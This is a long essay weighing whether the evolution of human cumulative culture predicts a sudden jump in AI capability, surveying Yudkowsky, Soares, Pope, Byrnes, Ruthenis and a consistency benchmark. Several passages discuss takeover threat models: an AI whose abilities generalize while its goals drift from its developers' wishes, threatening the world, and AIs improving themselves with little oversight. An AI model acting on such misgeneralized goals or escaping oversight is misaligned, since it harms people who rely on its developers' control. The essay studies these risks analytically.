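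If the loop drove human evolution, cumulative culture must be old. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places its earliest evidence in the Middle Pleistocene, roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago, when people began to make stone tools that are very hard to learn to make by observation alone. Some had several parts, such as a stone point fixed to a wooden shaft with adhesive. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault reached a similar date in a 2024 study of stone tools from the past 3.3 million years. They compared how complex the tools were to make with what other primates achieve and with the results of toolmaking experiments. The tools clearly exceeded what people could manage without inherited know-how only after about 600,000 years ago.

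By then people had been flaking stone for well over two million years. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps among the dated Oldowan sites of Africa and found none long enough to suggest that the skill had died out. Toolmaking thus seems to have survived for a very long time without improving much. But the record would also look unbroken if people kept reinventing simple tools. In that case, even the survival of the skill would owe little to culture.

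Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that some animal traditions also accumulate changes, and that human culture is special because it is open-ended, with no apparent limit to the kinds of things it can include. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, drew a related distinction between improving a technique that relies on effects people already exploit and finding new effects to exploit. A toolmaker who reshapes a spear point is improving an existing technique, while one who discovers that an adhesive will hold the point to a shaft has found a new effect, which makes a whole class of new tools possible. Derex thinks that only finding new effects makes human culture open-ended.

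Part of this disagreement is about what counts as accumulation, which affects the dates. Accumulation is hard to measure even in humans, and *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that two historical studies often cited as proof do not show technology becoming more complex. An open-ended culture in its early stages might look just like a limited one, since both would produce slightly better tools for a very long time. The improved tools of 600,000 years ago are therefore good evidence of accumulation but much weaker evidence that it could continue without limit.

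If culture is so useful, it is unclear why other species never developed it as far as humans did. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes modeling by Denton and colleagues which suggests that a species has to overcome several barriers before culture accumulates. If so, looking for a single decisive ingredient in humans may be a mistake.

### How sudden it was

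The case for a sudden change rests largely on art and ornament. Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* presents Stanford anthropologist Richard Klein's view that modern behavior began in East Africa about 45,000 years ago. His evidence includes beads made about 40,000 years ago at Enkapune Ya Muto, a cave in Kenya. Supporters of such a "human revolution" have suggested that the brain was reorganized around then and that language began with it. If they are right, people had skulls like ours for a very long time before their minds quickly became modern.

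McBrearty and Brooks replied that most of the supposedly new behaviors, including fine stone blades, bone tools, specialized hunting, long-distance trade and the use of pigment, had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier. These turn up at sites far apart in place and time, as one would expect if people developed modern behavior piece by piece. McBrearty and Brooks attribute the impression of a revolution to a European bias, because the whole package seems to arrive at once in places that the people who developed it reached late. But Klein also places the revolution in Africa, so he and they disagree about how fast the change happened.

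Supporters of a late date have questioned the early finds. One of them, quoted in a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, wants to see "relatively large numbers of highly patterned objects" from sealed layers before accepting claims of art from before 50,000 years ago. This requirement is a reasonable guard against stray objects that have slipped into older soil, but it also favors a late date, because small groups leave few objects and most of what people carve, paint or wear rots away. Even so, archaeologists have dated shell beads from Blombos Cave in South Africa to about 76,000 years ago, well before Klein's revolution.

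Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African finds by region and found neither a moment when the full package appeared nor a steady build-up across the continent. Innovations came at different times in different places, with long periods of little change. They see no link to a change in the brain and give more weight to population size and contact between populations. They think these scattered groups took many millennia to reach the "critical mass" that the ratchet needed.

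This is still a threshold, but in the number of connected people rather than in any individual's intelligence. It fits the experiments in which larger groups improved their designs more, and Henrich's isolated groups that lost their boats. It seems to conflict with Paige and Perreault's much earlier date, unless there were two stages. For hundreds of thousands of years, people may have had techniques that no individual could have invented, before there were enough people to keep adding more.

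How sudden the rise of humans looks depends on the measure, so anyone comparing it with AI has to specify one. Brains grew over more than two million years, at a rising rate, and had reached their modern size by the time our species appeared. Stone tools stayed simple for even longer, then became more complex within the last 600,000 years or so. Population grew most after farming began, rising by rough estimates from a few million people to about a billion in 1800 and more than eight billion today. Much of our power over nature, including engines, antibiotics and nuclear weapons, is less than 250 years old.

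In the 300,000-year history of *Homo sapiens*, farming began after about 96 percent of the time had passed, writing after 98 percent and industry after 99.9 percent. No evidence suggests that brains improved much just before any of these. The writer David Chapman, quoted in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, concludes that for hundreds of thousands of years humans "were not more powerful than chimpanzees", and that culture rather than greater innate intelligence made them more powerful.

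He overstates how weak early humans were. They had fire and spears, and they had settled every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees remained in the forests and woodlands of Africa. But he is right that a larger brain cannot be the whole explanation. Herculano-Houzel estimates that Neanderthals had about as many neurons as we do, yet they never farmed. The brain may have made cumulative culture possible, but people with modern brains then spent well over 200,000 years without farms, cities or writing.

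## Whether the human case tells us about AI

The argument that AI will repeat the human jump has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Small changes to an ape's brain produced an enormous gap in power.
2. They did so because of a general feature of intelligence, rather than something peculiar to apes or to natural selection.
3. AI training will meet the same feature.
4. So at some point AI will show a similar jump.

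Farming began long after modern brains evolved, so the first premise is wrong if it means that a better brain was enough by itself. A defender can still say that the brain made everything else possible. Most of the debate has been about the other two premises.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares infer

Yudkowsky made the most detailed case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he asked whether minds get harder to improve as they get better. He argued that if each advance had required ten times as much evolution as the one before, the later stages of human evolution should have been far longer than the earlier ones. By his dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to us took 1.8 million. He admitted that this is hard to quantify, because the two intervals may not contain equal amounts of improvement.

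He therefore adds an argument from the mathematics of selection. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a small fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3 percent and half a million individuals, the chance is 6 percent and the spread takes 875 generations. With a hundredth of that advantage, the chance falls to 0.06 percent and the spread takes 87,500 generations, or roughly two million years. So if successive improvements to the brain had each brought a much smaller advantage than the last, human evolution would have almost stopped.

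The brain's energy use supports the same conclusion. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do its usual work on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favor a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. Human ancestors instead evolved larger brains that used more energy, so better designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

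Yudkowsky argues from this that AI could improve at an accelerating rate. Natural selection improved brains from outside, under fairly steady pressure, but an AI that redesigns itself would apply its own intelligence to the task, so each gain would speed up the next. He expects such an AI either to stall early, because it cannot find worthwhile improvements, or to keep accelerating, and he thinks outcomes in between are unlikely.

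Yudkowsky's evidence supports less than this. It covers the range from ape to human, whereas AI would have to keep improving beyond the human level. He sees no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just past that level, but he also thinks there has been no strong selection for larger brains in recent evolutionary history. Selection also depends on number of offspring, not ability. If people preferred clever mates, as he has suggested, a tiny gain in ability could have brought a large gain in offspring, so improvements could have kept spreading even as they got smaller.

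In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares called the expected jump the "sharp left turn", now its best-known name. He guesses that some team will build an AI that generalizes far beyond its training and masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less on its own. The AI would not need to be trained specifically for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering. He also predicts that whatever had kept the AI's goals in line with its developers' wishes would not generalize along with its abilities.

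Soares bases this prediction on the idea that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He believes a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies every particular sum, and that a system that gets far enough would naturally come to think in this general way. The prediction is not about recursive self-improvement, since humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

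That would be the general feature the argument requires, but Soares mostly asserts it. He lists the usual objections, including that evolution was a crude optimizer, that humans may not be far above the evolutionary trend, and that culture caused the human jump in capability and cannot cause a second one. He then declines to argue further, so replies to these objections have to come from other writers.

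### A large gap in what?

As evidence that humans broke with the trend, Soares cites how far our machines outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. But natural selection never rewarded any animal for carrying cargo. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by the research group AI Impacts of arguments for a sudden advance around artificial general intelligence (AGI), instead judges humans by what selection did favor, which was short-term physical and social success. It says it is unclear that humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier hominins.

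Hanson makes a similar point about population in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011). Whatever first set humans apart made the number of people the land could support grow faster, but did not immediately raise that number. So the jump is obvious when we measure humans' power over nature today, but hard to find in how well early humans lived.

AI Impacts would find the argument more compelling if individual humans proved radically superior to apes on particular cognitive tests. The comparison of toddlers with apes doesn't settle whether they are. The toddlers only matched chimpanzees on physical tasks, but they were years away from an adult's abilities. Testing educated adults would raise a different problem, because they would owe much of any advantage to other people's discoveries.

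### Shared knowledge or better brains

Hanson thinks this inherited knowledge is the key human advantage. He argues in *Debating Yudkowsky* that chimpanzees have some culture but not enough, because culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. He thinks humans could come to dominate without any large advance in brain architecture.

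This account includes a threshold, but AI may already have crossed it by learning from human writing. If so, AI cannot get the same benefit by crossing it again.

Yudkowsky first replies to the objection that humans may be barely over the threshold. People pass on skills slowly, through speech and practice, whereas thousands of copies of an AI could transfer complete skills to one another. He then considers the counterargument that the first step may bring the largest gain. Going from no accumulation to 1 percent of what is possible might multiply a civilization's output far more than going from 1 percent to 99 percent. But if so, it is odd that the printing press, and later the industrial revolution, seem to have brought greater gains than speech or writing.

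The printing press is good evidence that sharing knowledge can pay off more than once. It doesn't support the claim that better brains were responsible for the gains, because the first people to read printed books had the same brains as their grandparents. It suggests that AI capabilities could jump if systems began to share what they learn much more fully, even if no individual system became better designed.

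Hanson doubts that such a jump would let one project get far ahead of the rest. Latecomers to farming and industry still made big gains, but chimpanzees couldn't copy humans well enough or work alongside them. Rival AI laboratories seem more like neighboring farmers than like chimpanzees, at least while they can read one another's papers and hire one another's staff.

Culture and individual intelligence are also hard to separate. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe "individual cognition" accounts, which hold that humans accumulate more complex cultures mainly because individual humans evolved greater intelligence. In one of Yudkowsky's imagined exchanges, chimpanzees that can transfer skills directly from brain to brain would still probably never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. If culture and intelligence were each useless without the other, we can't say how much of our power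 came from brains.

### Whether evolution neglected something useful

Paul Christiano objected in a 2018 essay that natural selection among chimpanzees mostly did not favor skill at technology, science or building up a culture. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but selection did not favor these changes because they did little for the individual. Passing on knowledge mostly helps the group. Once culture became advantageous, selection could produce many easy improvements in quick succession, and an ability it had neglected would seem to improve suddenly. AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes the objection at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

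Unlike evolution, AI developers select for usefulness throughout, so they should pick up easy improvements as they go. If Christiano is right, human capability jumped because evolution had neglected usefulness, and AI capability will jump only where developers have neglected something too. AI Impacts adds that someone selecting for human-like success could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like us but somewhat less capable.

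Ngo asks why other species never developed much proto-culture, meaning the rudiments of language, imitation and teaching. Ngo gives very rough odds of 40 percent that it is of little use until an animal is close to human in other respects, 45 percent that evolution overlooked it, and 15 percent that it is too complex to evolve before certain other abilities. Only the second explanation supports Christiano. Under the other two, AI developers could see the same jump however carefully they select.

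The case for uselessness draws on experiments suggesting that culture becomes much more valuable as copying gets more accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill lasts for an average of ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent it lasts for 20 people, and at 99 percent for 100. Equal gains in accuracy therefore extend a skill's life by larger and larger amounts. One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so a species that slowly got better at copying might add lasting skills one at a time, without any jump in their number. Ngo agreed that the argument was not conclusive.

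The argument that evolution overlooked culture is that culture needs more than one individual. Language is useful only when there is a speaker and a listener who can trust what the speaker says. Selection acts mainly on individuals, so it would have favored culture only weakly at first. But altruism faces the same obstacle and still evolved in chimpanzees and other animals, perhaps beginning among relatives. If proto-culture would have been even more useful than altruism, it is strange that it never appeared.

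Ngo also imagines breeding monkeys, always selecting those that have made the most progress toward a technological civilization. Christiano's view implies that the monkeys would get there much more smoothly than our ancestors did. Ngo leans slightly toward expecting progress about as abrupt as ours. This seems to me the best way to pose the question, because AI development is far more like the breeding program than like the evolution of apes.

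### Whether developers could make the same mistake

Even if evolution did overlook culture, AI developers could overlook things too. Ngo gives the example of neural networks, which are the basis of modern AI. The field dismissed them after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple networks.

Developers also know less about what they are building than most engineers do. They choose a task and a way to score it, and the training algorithm determines the rest. They may therefore train a model on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader abilities follow. In that case an important ability could arise as a side effect, as Christiano thinks it did in humans.

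An oversight could also matter more the longer it lasts, because computing power keeps growing. If computing power can substitute for ideas, its steady growth will smooth out the effect of irregular discoveries. If the two multiply each other, an idea that would have brought a small jump in one decade could bring a large one in the next. Ngo suspected that AI had moved toward the second situation, as researchers relied less on built-in knowledge of particular subjects and more on large-scale training.

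Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the talk of oversights was misleading. He compared evolution to a physics student who eventually takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast because of their physics training. The student's ability in algebra jumps only because they had been working on something else. Evolution likewise was not selecting for intelligence or culture, but AI developers are. Ngo replied that developers may still fail to select for the right thing. Ngo's own analysis moved him only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

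### What each generation loses

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human jump has a specific cause that AI training doesn't share. Evolution adjusts the genome slightly once per generation. Brains learn throughout life, but other animals lose nearly all of what they learn when they die, while humans pass some of it on through culture. If a brain makes two updates a second, which Pope considers conservative, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of this learning, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than the genome.

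AI training does not waste learning on this scale. Developers put much of their computing power into one long training run, and the model keeps the result. They start each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If a new model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, reusing all of the old run would save only a tenth of the computing power the new model needs.

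Pope therefore thinks forecasters should not use human evolution to predict how fast AI will advance. He still considers a fast takeoff possible, either because AIs contribute to AI research or because they seek out new training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human case, since neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

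Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Many animals already pass on more than genes, since the young imitate their parents and beavers inherit dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another do so, which suggests a large capacity for imitation. If monkeys could preserve what they learned, and doing so was so valuable, it is puzzling that they gained so little from it.

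Kulveit suggests that a different event may have mattered more. Ideas spread from brain to brain, and at some point the average idea may have begun to produce more than one copy of itself. This is the same condition as in the nuclear pile, *k* above 1, and it would have started a second kind of evolution much faster than the first. In his fable, our ancestors gain a magical power as soon as they repeat one particular string of 128 bits. They could have been well able to pass on strings long before anyone came across the right one. If culture began with a lucky find like that, a jump in AI is more plausible. Kulveit's main point is that nobody understands the origin of culture well enough to rule this out.

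One reader defended Pope by arguing that these older channels are far weaker than speech. A dam contains no instructions, and imitation teaches how to do something but not why it works. The reader suggested that humans differ from other animals in repeatedly improving what they inherit. This fits the archaeological record better than Pope's wording, since hominins flaked stone for more than two million years without improving the technique much. But it also undermines Pope's argument, because if they passed the skill on for all that time without a jump in ability, passing on knowledge cannot be the whole cause of such a jump.

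Kulveit also disputed the claim that AI wastes little of what it learns. When a user explained something new to GPT-4 in 2023, the information did not carry over to a new conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of missing ability in mind when they mention long-term memory.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He thinks the two routes to fast takeoff that Pope allows closely resemble human culture. AIs that improve AI are like humans working out how to teach other humans, and AIs that create their own training data are like parents preparing lessons for their children. He asks why these routes should not speed up progress by orders of magnitude when a laboratory could run many fast copies of one AI researcher. Pope sees a low resemblance to culture in AI research and a moderate one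 in data gathering. The size of the speedup depends on how much research AIs can take over and what else slows research down, and human evolution provides little evidence about either.

### A designer in place of evolution

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he argues that Pope leaves out most of what makes culture powerful. Open-ended progress requires people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope's argument covers only generating and sharing.

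Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new information, because they can tell which ideas make sense. An AI that generates ideas but can't judge them needs a human to do so, or it will produce more and more nonsense. Byrnes thought the public models of the time could not generate ideas, judge them and retain what they learned, all to a significant degree. A model might notice a mistake during a conversation, but it would not permanently correct what it knew. He expects a future kind of AI to do all three.

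He also replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev. She designs the human brain 100,000 years ago, giving it a learning algorithm and innate drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain. After testing her humans in Africa, she leaves them alone until 2025, when she is surprised to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Ev stands for AI developers, and a human lifetime of learning stands for AI training. Her long absence stands for a period in which AIs work things out without detailed human oversight.

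This avoids Pope's objection because Ev's humans transform the world without any change in the design of their brains, and the argument doesn't assume that evolution was wasteful. Byrnes also uses the story to argue that the human jump was not a one-time gain. He is confident that if Ev left for another 100,000 years, she would be even more surprised when she came back.

But the new analogy also predicts a different kind of jump. After Ev finishes her design, her humans go about 88,000 years without farming, and they gain power gradually from what they learn and build. The equivalent AI might look unremarkable in testing and become powerful only after long use. How long this took would depend on how fast it learned and how closely people supervised it, and developers can watch an AI much more closely than Ev watched her humans. Byrnes would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training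 run, lasting perhaps a couple of years.

### How much one case can support

Mowshowitz tests whether the human case is evidence by supposing that civilization had taken millions of years of slow, steady gains to reach its present state. We would surely then think a jump in AI less likely, he argues, so the jump that did happen should make us think one more likely. Pope replies that his explanation makes the human jump almost certain whether or not intelligence has a general tendency to jump, so the human jump can't be evidence for such a tendency.

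Who is right depends on how confident one is in Pope's explanation. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance of a general tendency, which would certainly have produced the human jump. They also think that without it, the jump was certain if Pope's explanation is correct and had a 10 percent chance if it isn't. If they are sure Pope is right, they should stay at 20 percent. If they think he has a 50 percent chance of being right, they should move to 31 percent, and if they are sure he is wrong, to 71 percent.

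Because the causes of the human jump are still disputed, I think a modest increase like the middle figure's is reasonable. The human case should make a jump in AI seem somewhat more likely, but good evidence from AI itself could easily outweigh it.

The human case also shows that a process without foresight can get from ape to human in a few million years while leaving the basic anatomy of the brain much the same. Yudkowsky infers that the last stretch to human intelligence should be fairly short for engineers too. He would be astonished if engineers who had taken eighty years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* needed another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*, because the two brains have so much in common. But his inference assumes that AI develops in roughly the same order as animals did. Language models learned to write from human text without first acquiring the senses and movements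 of an ape.

The human case is also a biased sample, because humans could study the jump only if it had occurred. Even if intelligence like ours is extremely rare, anyone who wonders about it will live on a planet where it evolved. We can therefore infer little about how likely it was from the fact that it evolved here. We can still learn from how quickly it arose, because a civilization that developed gradually would also have had people to ask the question. This objection therefore doesn't invalidate Mowshowitz's test.

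Yudkowsky illustrates the bias with people who have five hours to pick five locks, each of which would take more than five hours on average. The few who succeed will tend to have spent about equally long on each lock, even if one normally takes ten hours and another a hundred. Similarly, if evolution needed several very improbable steps to produce us, we should expect them to be spread fairly evenly across Earth's history. The origin of life and the origin of multicellular organisms are plausible candidates. Yudkowsky argues that the interval from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short to be one of these steps, so this part of our evolution probably did not require extraordinary luck.

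Looking only at our own lineage introduces another bias, because only a species whose intelligence has improved a great deal can ask how readily intelligence improves. Chimpanzees have had just as long to evolve since our lineages separated, and they did not develop anything like our technology. Even if improvements brought diminishing returns in most lineages, we would still see large gains in our own.

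Yudkowsky treats our lead over other species as evidence for his side. If returns diminished, he argues, the leading species would slow down and others would nearly catch up. For example, there are millions of poisonous species, and none is far ahead of all the others. But the argument holds only if selection favored intelligence in other species about as strongly as it did in ours, and Christiano's objection gives reason to doubt that.

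## Whether general intelligence is a single threshold

If we ask what happens when general intelligence arrives, we assume that it arrives at a particular point. Whether it does depends partly on the definition. Google DeepMind describes AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The philosopher Susan Schneider's "strict AGI" has to behave just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. For Steven Byrnes, an AI would have to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, requires only uneven expert-level competence that gets results across many cognitive tasks.

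AI met Duraisamy's definition of general intelligence some time ago, but it may never meet Schneider's, because chatbots already surpass people in so many ways that developers would have to make them less capable to qualify.

### The case for all or nothing

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about how to give AI safe goals, argued in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it. Ruthenis starts from an analogy with Turing completeness. Given enough time and memory, a Turing-complete system can perform any computation that any other computer can, while a system that falls just short cannot.

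Ruthenis thinks the equivalent for minds is a general method for building new abstractions and reasoning with them. For example, people think of a mass of traders as a market and a long series of chess moves as a strategy. A market follows different rules from a single trader, but people can learn those rules. The world has many such layers, from particle physics to geopolitics, so a mind with a fixed set of abstractions would eventually meet something it could not learn. Ruthenis regards the small size of human working memory as a limit on quantity, which pen and paper can ease.

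On this view, the language models of 2023 had a vast number of abstractions but could not make new ones. If you tell a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 plus vulpnftj, it outputs 2. Ruthenis suggests that the model has only put a new name into a pattern for variables it learned in training, and that models do everything this way, using patterns as broad as "do mathematical reasoning".

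A general method might not make an AI powerful immediately, since the rest of the system might rarely use it at first. Ruthenis points out that humans with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for a very long time. Such a delay would also make the threshold hard to detect. A model that plays a new game well might be blending two games it already knows, and most people would fail a test that required inventing a new science.

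One commenter replied that Turing completeness is a very low bar. Even Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbors, meets it. If the bar for general intelligence is similarly low, AI may have crossed it by 1995, with everything since then a matter of degree.

The commenter also asked what we would see if there were no threshold. Ruthenis answered that some animals would succeed in ways we couldn't understand. For example, octopuses might carry out useful plans without our ever working out why the plans succeeded. Since we seem able to make sense of any animal, Ruthenis concludes that humans are fully general. But our success with octopuses may show only that we are smarter than they are. We might also mistake a pattern beyond our understanding for noise.

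Another commenter accepted that there is a threshold but didn't expect a jump in ability there. A model's skills may become broad and complex enough to handle any new abstraction, with little difference in ability just before and after that point. Ruthenis replied that a mind past this point can build each abstraction on the last without outside feedback, which starts a new feedback loop. The commenter agreed but saw no reason for this loop to be much stronger than existing ones, such as AI helping people improve AI.

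Ruthenis reasoned that existing data may contain answers people have missed, so an AI could make discoveries faster by thinking than people can by experiment. The example was protein folding, where AI found better methods than people had. However, that AI was specialized, so the example doesn't show that general intelligence would bring a sudden run of discoveries.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that "general intelligence" is not a single capacity. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are so many of both that any way of combining them into one score is arbitrary.

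Suppose an AI scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in vision, and a person scores 60 and 90. If the two scores count equally, the person wins by 75 to 67.5. If mathematics counts for three quarters, the AI wins by about 81 to 68. The ranking depends on the weights, and no fact about intelligence determines which weights to use.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on Schneider's criticism of the linear model, in which AI advances along a single scale from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence. Schneider describes today's chatbots as "savant systems", far better than people at some things and worse at others. She warns that anyone who expects AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard.

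On this view, odd mistakes are weak evidence of low intelligence. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways nobody can see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to image features that people can't see, which counts against critics' claim that these errors prove the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has broad abilities.

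If they are right, general intelligence never arrives at a definite moment, but a cascade could still begin. An AI with the particular skills that AI research requires could start a feedback loop even if it could not reliably count the mugs in a photograph.

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis rejects the idea that language models are intelligent in their own strange way. People are also better at some subjects than others, but a model may solve one problem and fail a very similar one that anyone who solved the first could solve. Ruthenis infers that models can solve little beyond problems whose solutions were in their training data and close variants of those problems. Giving models several versions of the same easy problem is one way to test this.

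### A test with easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains an original question and three variants, which change details such as names or layout but keep the same logic. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept only questions that at least one screening model got wrong. At least three of four people also had to solve each original without tools.

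Each model answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated how often it would answer a question correctly on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
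| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five average about 97 percent on a single try and 86 percent when all 16 tries must be correct. Their errors cluster on a few questions, and they answer most of the others correctly every time. If the errors were spread randomly across questions, the second figure would be only about 60 percent.

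Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the underlying ability. When one of the top 12 models made a mistake on any of a problem's four versions, it usually did so on only one and got the other three right on every try. This looks like the pattern Ruthenis describes, in which a model solves one problem and fails a nearly identical one.

The causes of the errors fit Ruthenis's explanation less well. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, classified about 73 percent of the wrong answers as misreadings of an image. It classified only 8 percent as answers to the familiar version of a question whose details had changed, which is the mistake to expect from a system that relies on stored solutions.

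The results fit the idea of strange intelligence better. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions and best on vision, while the models did the reverse. Extra thinking also helped the models more on some types of question than on others. When Gemini 4 Carbon thought less, its consistency fell by 42 percentage points on the mathematical questions and by only 3 on vision.

Inconsistency alone doesn't show a lack of general intelligence, because people make mistakes too. Individual people got 91 percent of the original questions right, less than the best models scored on a single try. Nobody tested people on all 16, but if their mistakes were random, they would score about 21 percent at that error rate. The researchers also chose questions likely to cause model errors, so the exam overstates how often models fail in everyday use. And the exam doesn't test whether models can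 learn something new, which matters most to Ruthenis.

AI's recent results in mathematics are a more serious problem for Ruthenis. *A Bear Case* predicted that language models would probably not "solve" mathematics, and conceded that its other predictions might fail if they did. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, Ruthenis was surer than ever that these models would not become AGI, but still gave them roughly a 20 percent chance of transforming the world. A year later AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and in November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers.

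Ruthenis may still be right about fields where answers are hard to check, unlike proofs, which computers can check. But it is now difficult to argue that models only make small variations on what people already know.

### The missing piece

One missing ability could hold back a model that has everything else general intelligence requires. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested long-term memory and continual learning as candidates. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that in people the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly. A language model spreads its knowledge across its whole network and has no equivalent of the hippocampus.

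Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed. An AI succeeds at each of nine steps 95 percent of the time, but at the tenth, which requires remembering what it learned last week, only 10 percent of the time. It completes about 6 percent of projects. If developers raise its success rate on the tenth step to 90 percent, it completes about 57 percent, nine times as many. Making the other nine steps perfect instead would raise the completion rate only to 10 percent. A test that averaged the ten skills would show a much smaller gain from improving the tenth step, from 86.5 to 94.5 percent.

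Whichever missing capability is added last will seem to matter most. If two steps in a task each start with a 10 percent success rate, fixing the first raises the success rate for the whole task from 0.7 to 6 percent, and fixing the second then raises it to 54 percent. But if the weak step improves gradually, so does overall success. Once no capability is missing, further gains are small unless the AI can now do something that starts a feedback loop.

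In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI has had a limited economic effect because it lacks certain abilities. He dismisses the usual explanation, that firms are slow to adopt new technology, as "cope".

It is less clear which ability is missing. Developers can already let a model keep notes or read very long documents. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that these methods can't replace changes to the model's weights. He doesn't think such models could invent new fields of science even if they worked alone for the equivalent of a hundred years. He also believes repeatedly retraining a model on its own ideas wouldn't work, though he doesn't argue for this there.

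Retraining may not be enough, partly because models need far more examples than people do to grasp a new concept. The Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that people learn to drive from limited experience, while a language model trained on every book about driving still can't drive. Models may also lack research taste, meaning judgement about which problems and results are worth pursuing.

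### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Byrnes expects the missing ability to come from a different kind of AI. In 2025 he argued that language models will never become superintelligent, and that someone will eventually discover how the human cortex learns and build AI that learns the same way. He thinks the method must be fairly simple, because the cortex has much the same structure throughout and the plan for the whole brain has to fit among about 25,000 genes. Yet this one design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets.

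Byrnes expects brain-like AI to seem irrelevant until shortly before it is superintelligent. Language models became useful early by imitating human writing, but brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. Few people would notice it until it could do something that language models couldn't, and by then its builders would have done most of the work needed to reach superintelligence. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes little more.

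Byrnes expects superintelligence to follow the first impressive results after at most about 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time. That transition could even happen within a single training run. He guesses that training would need less than a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022, perhaps just one gaming graphics card. The AI would not have to improve itself, although it might.

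One reader challenged Byrnes's hardware estimate on the grounds that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Storing each as one byte would take 100 terabytes, roughly 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. The comparison is crude because nobody knows how many bytes it takes to represent a synapse, but Byrnes's estimate also depends on unproven opinions about what the brain computes.

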